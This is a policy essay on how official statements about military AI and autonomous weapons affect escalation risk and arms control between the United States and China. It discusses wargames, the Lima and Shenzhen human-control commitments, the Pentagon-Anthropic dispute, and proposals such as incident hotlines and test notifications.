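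Accidents are a further danger because the victim has to guess whether somebody ordered the attack. Suppose a drone attacks a coastguard ship after its software mistakes the ship for a missile boat. If the drone's owner has long boasted that its drones are precise and obey orders perfectly, the victim has more reason to think the attack was deliberate. An owner that had described its drones as hunting independently could more easily blame the software, but its rival might suspect an excuse. Officials can make this worse by promising that a human approves every strike, since any mistaken strike then looks like somebody's decision.

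On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not report it as a real attack. An automated system might have treated the warning as real. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators mainly entered information that supported their existing fears, and its results contributed to a Soviet alert during a NATO nuclear exercise that November. A program that collected foreign officials' boasts about AI today could mislead its users in the same way.

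### What wargames have added

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the American research organization RAND, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate, and that sending crewed forces might deter better than sending uncrewed ones.

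The game was exploratory. Most of the weapons in it did not exist yet, so its designers had to invent how those weapons would behave. Its results are best treated as a list of things that could go wrong, because they cannot show how often any of those things would happen.

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Participants retaliated less for the loss of a drone because nobody had died. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make small clashes easier to contain, even if their speed makes large ones harder to stop. The drones in these games were remotely piloted, so participants did not have to consider whether a machine had started the fight.

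Automation may also give an enemy something to hack. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in which officers, officials and academics from around the world managed a crisis. Many players who could exploit a flaw in the enemy's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. A government that boasts of running its nuclear forces with advanced software may show rivals where to look for weaknesses.

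### Chinese scholars on escalation

Chinese experts have similar fears. In the articles that Bresnick reviewed in 2024, scholars worried that AI would speed up combat until people could not keep up, and that leaders might have too little time to understand a crisis before it grew. Some earlier PLA writers were more confident that skilled commanders could control how far a war escalated.

American officials have a reason to be careful with claims about the speed of military AI, because some Chinese readers already fear losing control. An American general who says that AI will let US forces act before an enemy can think may mean to deter an attack on Taiwan, but a Chinese reader with that fear could conclude that the PLA must move first or automate its own response.

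In a 2022 study cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, Zhao reports that the mainstream Chinese view is that Russia's largely ambiguous nuclear threats over Ukraine succeeded in limiting Western involvement. If Chinese leaders agree, they have little reason to make the explicit or automated threats that worked better in the British surveys. Ambiguous threats leave a leader free to back down, which an automated system is designed to prevent.

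The scholars' fears of losing control could support very different policies. An officer who expects American drones to attack within seconds might ask for a direct telephone line to the American commander, or for permission to let Chinese drones fire without waiting for an order.

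## Promises of human control and the prospects for arms control

American and Chinese leaders have both promised that people will stay in control of military AI. A Chinese officer who believed the American promise would have less reason to let drones fire without an order. Such promises can reassure a rival only if it expects them to be kept during a war.

### Why a promise about software is hard to believe

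A government can sincerely promise human control now and still have strong reasons to break that promise later. Suppose a navy has 1,000 attack drones and requires a person to approve every strike. This rule barely limits the navy in peacetime. In a war, enemy jamming cuts the links to 700 of the drones, which are then useless unless the navy lets them choose their own targets. If the software can already do this, the navy could make all 700 usable again by changing a setting before launch. A rival's planners should therefore expect the promise to be weakest in wartime, even if they think the navy's officers are sincere.

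A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is easier to believe, because few leaders want a machine to decide whether their country survives. It probably also changes their behavior less, since most would have kept control anyway.

Arms control treaties have usually relied on inspection as well as trust. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are studying how neural networks produce their outputs, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

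### What governments have promised

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed the legally non-binding declaration, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states agree to use military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. This allows a drone to pick its own targets, as long as a commander is accountable for releasing it. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that other states endorsed that November left this out, although the United States had already made the same promise for its own forces in its 2022 nuclear policy review.

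After President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Central Television's *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) described the commitment in almost the same words and added that the two leaders had agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The broadcaster repeated the commitment nearly two years later, after a change of American president, which suggests that Beijing still considered it worth citing.

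The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the analysis before it, so AI could still interpret radar data and recommend a launch. A leader with ten minutes to decide might depend heavily on that recommendation. The statement also does not cover Russia, the only country known to have built a system like Perimeter.

### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he called "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

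- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These would restrict armed forces to very different degrees. The first would require a person to take part each time an AI-guided drone decided to attack a truck. A general could meet the third by ordering an invasion, after which thousands of drones could choose targets on their own.

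"Involved" is also a weaker word than "in control". China Central Television repeated a CNN story from September 2026 that American forces had started preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. Just before they acted, officers rechecked the report and found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The forces came close to boarding the ship even though people were involved at every stage.

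Beijing described the meeting differently. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions or record that Trump agreed. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xinhua's longer Chinese account also presents the remark about AI as Xi's own appeal, and adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy.

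Trump gave NBC a third version, saying the two leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

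All three accounts could be accurate, since each may describe a different part of the conversation. But a PLA officer who read only Xinhua would not know that China had accepted any limit on military operations. In 2024, both governments published essentially the same commitment. The Shenzhen understanding is weaker evidence of restraint because its clearest description comes from a television appearance by a treasury secretary, who commands no forces.

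### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Rivals also judge a promise by what else the government says and does. In the early-2026 dispute over the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of AI models, Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had mainly used against firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

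The Pentagon said it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, but it objected to letting a supplier decide what the armed forces could do. These positions are consistent, because a government may refuse a contractual limit that it has no plan to exceed. But a foreign analyst could reasonably wonder why the Pentagon would fight so hard for a freedom it did not intend to use.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a dispute can outweigh a promise. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that American forces would keep people in control during a war. If 90% of governments that would keep people in control promise to do so, but so do 80% of those that would not, the promise raises the estimate only to 53%. If a government that would keep people in control has a 30% chance of getting into such a dispute, and one that would not has a 60% chance, the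 dispute then lowers the estimate to 36%. The promise changes the estimate less because a government that did not intend to keep it could still easily make it.

### The "Terminator" warning

China's defence ministry responded to the dispute on 11 March, when a reporter asked its spokesman Jiang Bin about the Pentagon's demand and about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang objected to unrestricted military use of AI, to letting it have too much influence over decisions about war, and to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He warned that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could become real.

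The Chinese and English versions of the ministry's statement both say that people must take the leading role in military uses of AI, but only the English adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The translator may simply have filled in an established Chinese position, so the difference doesn't prove an attempt to mislead. But foreign governments received a specific commitment about weapons that Chinese readers did not.

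News organizations then changed the emphasis again. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) kept the commitment about weapons and left out the film. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* put the film in its opening summary. Xinhua's readers would have seen a policy statement, while TRT World's might have remembered mainly an insult.

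The PLA's own writing complicates the warning. In *PLA Watch #18*, an Asia Society newsletter, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) found that PLA commentators were paying much more attention to AI-enabled warfare, and thought that American operations in Iran had probably increased that interest. The commentators wanted AI to help commanders understand a battle and act faster than the enemy, and some called for greater autonomy. But they also stressed human supervision. Some warned that if an AI system made repeated errors or its outputs could not be explained, officers would stop trusting it and commanders would lose authority.

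Morris and colleagues call Beijing's criticism "ultimately hypocritical" because the PLA is developing the same kinds of capabilities and will almost certainly use them. The charge is strongest against Jiang's complaint that AI has too much influence on decisions about war, since PLA writers want AI to have considerable influence on those decisions. It is weaker against his call for human control, which those writers also support. The PLA writers' articles are better evidence of Chinese intentions than Jiang's remarks, but neither shows what the PLA would do if keeping human control meant losing a battle.

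### Did harsh words stop the diplomacy?

The two governments kept reaching agreements throughout 2026 despite their boasts and accusations, which suggests that these statements did not destroy trust. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold official talks on AI, two months after the "Terminator" warning. In June, Trump signed the memorandum that accused competitors of neglecting human oversight, yet in September he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a formal dialogue would meet by November. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command only days after the September summit, and the Shenzhen meeting still went ahead seven weeks later.

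Hostile language evidently did not prevent these agreements, but none of them required either country to give up a weapon. Governments that distrust each other can still agree to talk. The two countries might have agreed to something more demanding without the hostile language, and no available evidence can rule this out.

The two governments also undercut their reassurances at around the time they gave them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. In the same interview where he described the understanding, Bessent said American companies had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions, but a Chinese official who believed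 him might still have concluded that Washington saw China as a threat.

### How declared positions shape treaty talks

The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Government experts have been discussing autonomous weapons there since 2017.

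In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It then defined these as weapons that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout a mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A Chinese drone that hunted tanks by itself would be an autonomous weapon as defined above, but it would fall outside China's definition if its operator could recall it.

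This definition lets China support a ban while giving up almost no military capability. It also means that an American official who warns that China is building autonomous weapons and a Chinese diplomat who says that China wants to ban them can both be honest, because they may be talking about different kinds of weapons.

Russia has long argued that existing international law makes a new treaty unnecessary. The United States has also resisted a binding treaty, and in December 2021 the Biden administration proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead.

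Votes at the United Nations (UN) and summit declarations commit governments to less, and positions on them have changed more. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it and China abstained. The United States supported another resolution the following year, then voted against one in November 2025. At the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, both the United States and China endorsed the joint statement. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, China did not endorse the declaration. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and the United States and China did not.

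Prospects for a treaty looked poor by the summer of 2026. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Robin Geiss, the director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, conceded in a lecture in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate. He thought countries broadly agreed that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, that people must control the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command. The Convention's members were due to hold a review conference that November, but they decide by consensus, so any one of Washington, Moscow or Beijing could block a new rule.

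### Boasts or interests?

Boasts could have hardened these positions. A Chinese negotiator who had read about an American "hellscape" of drones might well advise against any limit on Chinese ones. The best evidence for this is the Seoul summit, which took place three months after Admiral Paparo's remark. But the Seoul document also called for human control over nuclear weapons, and Xi agreed to that with Biden two months later. China was therefore still willing to make at least one promise about military AI, which suggests it objected to the forum or to other parts of the text.

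Interests explain most of the record better than officials' statements do. China had chosen its narrow definition, and Washington had rejected a binding treaty, before any American official announced Replicator or spoke of a hellscape. All three governments expect autonomous weapons to be useful, and a treaty they could not verify might bind an honest state more than a dishonest one. Washington changed its vote after a new president took office with a general dislike of international regulation, and the change is hard to connect to anything a Chinese or Russian official had said about drones.

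Better inspection methods would not by themselves produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. It expired even though both countries had decades of practice counting warheads and missiles.

Officials' statements probably affect arms control mostly in small ways. A delegation that already opposes a treaty can quote a rival's boast to justify its position to undecided countries. A government that has described its autonomous weapons as essential to deterring a war will also find it more embarrassing to accept limits on them.

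### Channels, definitions and notice of tests

Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal limits and recommend *confidence-building measures*. These reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without requiring anyone to give up weapons.

The new channel for AI incidents could be the most useful, if it works. China Central Television quoted Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, as saying that he understood it was already operating. The programme compared it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. If an American drone strayed towards a Chinese ship, an officer could use such a channel to explain within minutes that its navigation had failed. Katagiri and Min's study of the Berlin Crisis suggests that private messages also carry more weight than public ones. But the channel would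 help only if the other side answered, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary.

The channel could also carry corrections. For example, many foreign outlets never printed the Air Force's denial of Colonel Hamilton's rogue-drone story. A private message would have reached Beijing without relying on press coverage, though an analyst who suspected a cover-up would still have wanted to see test records.

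Agreed definitions would make promises and accusations easier to judge. The Shenzhen understanding would mean more if the two governments specified what counts as a "major" operation and what the person involved has to do. They could require an officer to approve the type of target, the area and the time limit before a drone attacks. Russian and Chinese drafters might resist such detail, and new technology could soon make it obsolete. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI advances faster than diplomats usually negotiate.

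Governments could also notify each other of tests. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. A similar notice for a large drone exercise could give the date, the area and the number of aircraft without revealing any software. This would make a surprise less likely, but it would not cover tests run entirely in computer simulations, which satellites cannot detect and where engineers can do much of the work on autonomy.

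Geiss went further and proposed a pause on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define, and hoped that Washington and Beijing would discuss it. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA colonel who spoke at the same event, said the two countries should lead in writing the rules. Each would first need a way to tell whether the other had crossed a threshold.

### Making restraint costly

The most demanding remedy is to give up something of value. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They mean AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks and might give its owner a decisive advantage over every other country. Their argument also helps in thinking about autonomous weapons.

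Costly signals, which use the four mechanisms described earlier, face two problems. The first is a *power shift*. A promise has to hold after the country that made it has become much stronger, when penalties that seem large today may look trivial. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. Other countries might no longer be able to punish it, and its own voters might not want to if they had gained from the breach.

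The second is a *type shift*, in which the government's intentions change. If each new administration has a 30% chance of dropping a promise, the promise has about a 34% chance of surviving three changes of administration. This is a practical concern, since the United States supported the UN resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but withdrew its support in 2025.

Patell and Guest still think restraint may be feasible, because a rival is unlikely to be certain that it is in danger. Suppose a rival would consider a preventive attack if it saw more than a 10% chance that the United States would use AI to destroy it as an independent state. If the rival were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have to convince it that the chance of misuse was below 10%. If the rival saw only a 30% chance of the United States gaining that advantage, the United States would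 only have to convince it that the chance of misuse was below about 33%, so modest reassurance could be enough.

They also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that would make the feared action very difficult or impossible. These guarantees avoid much of the difficulty with promises because the rival no longer has to guess what a future president will want.

For drones, a rough equivalent would be to build some without the processor needed to recognize and choose targets. A rival that captured one could confirm that the part was missing, which is far easier than proving that software will stay switched off. But these drones would be useless once jamming cut their radio links, so a navy that expects heavy jamming in the Taiwan Strait would be giving up the feature it most wants, autonomous targeting. The owner could also be hiding other drones that had the processor.
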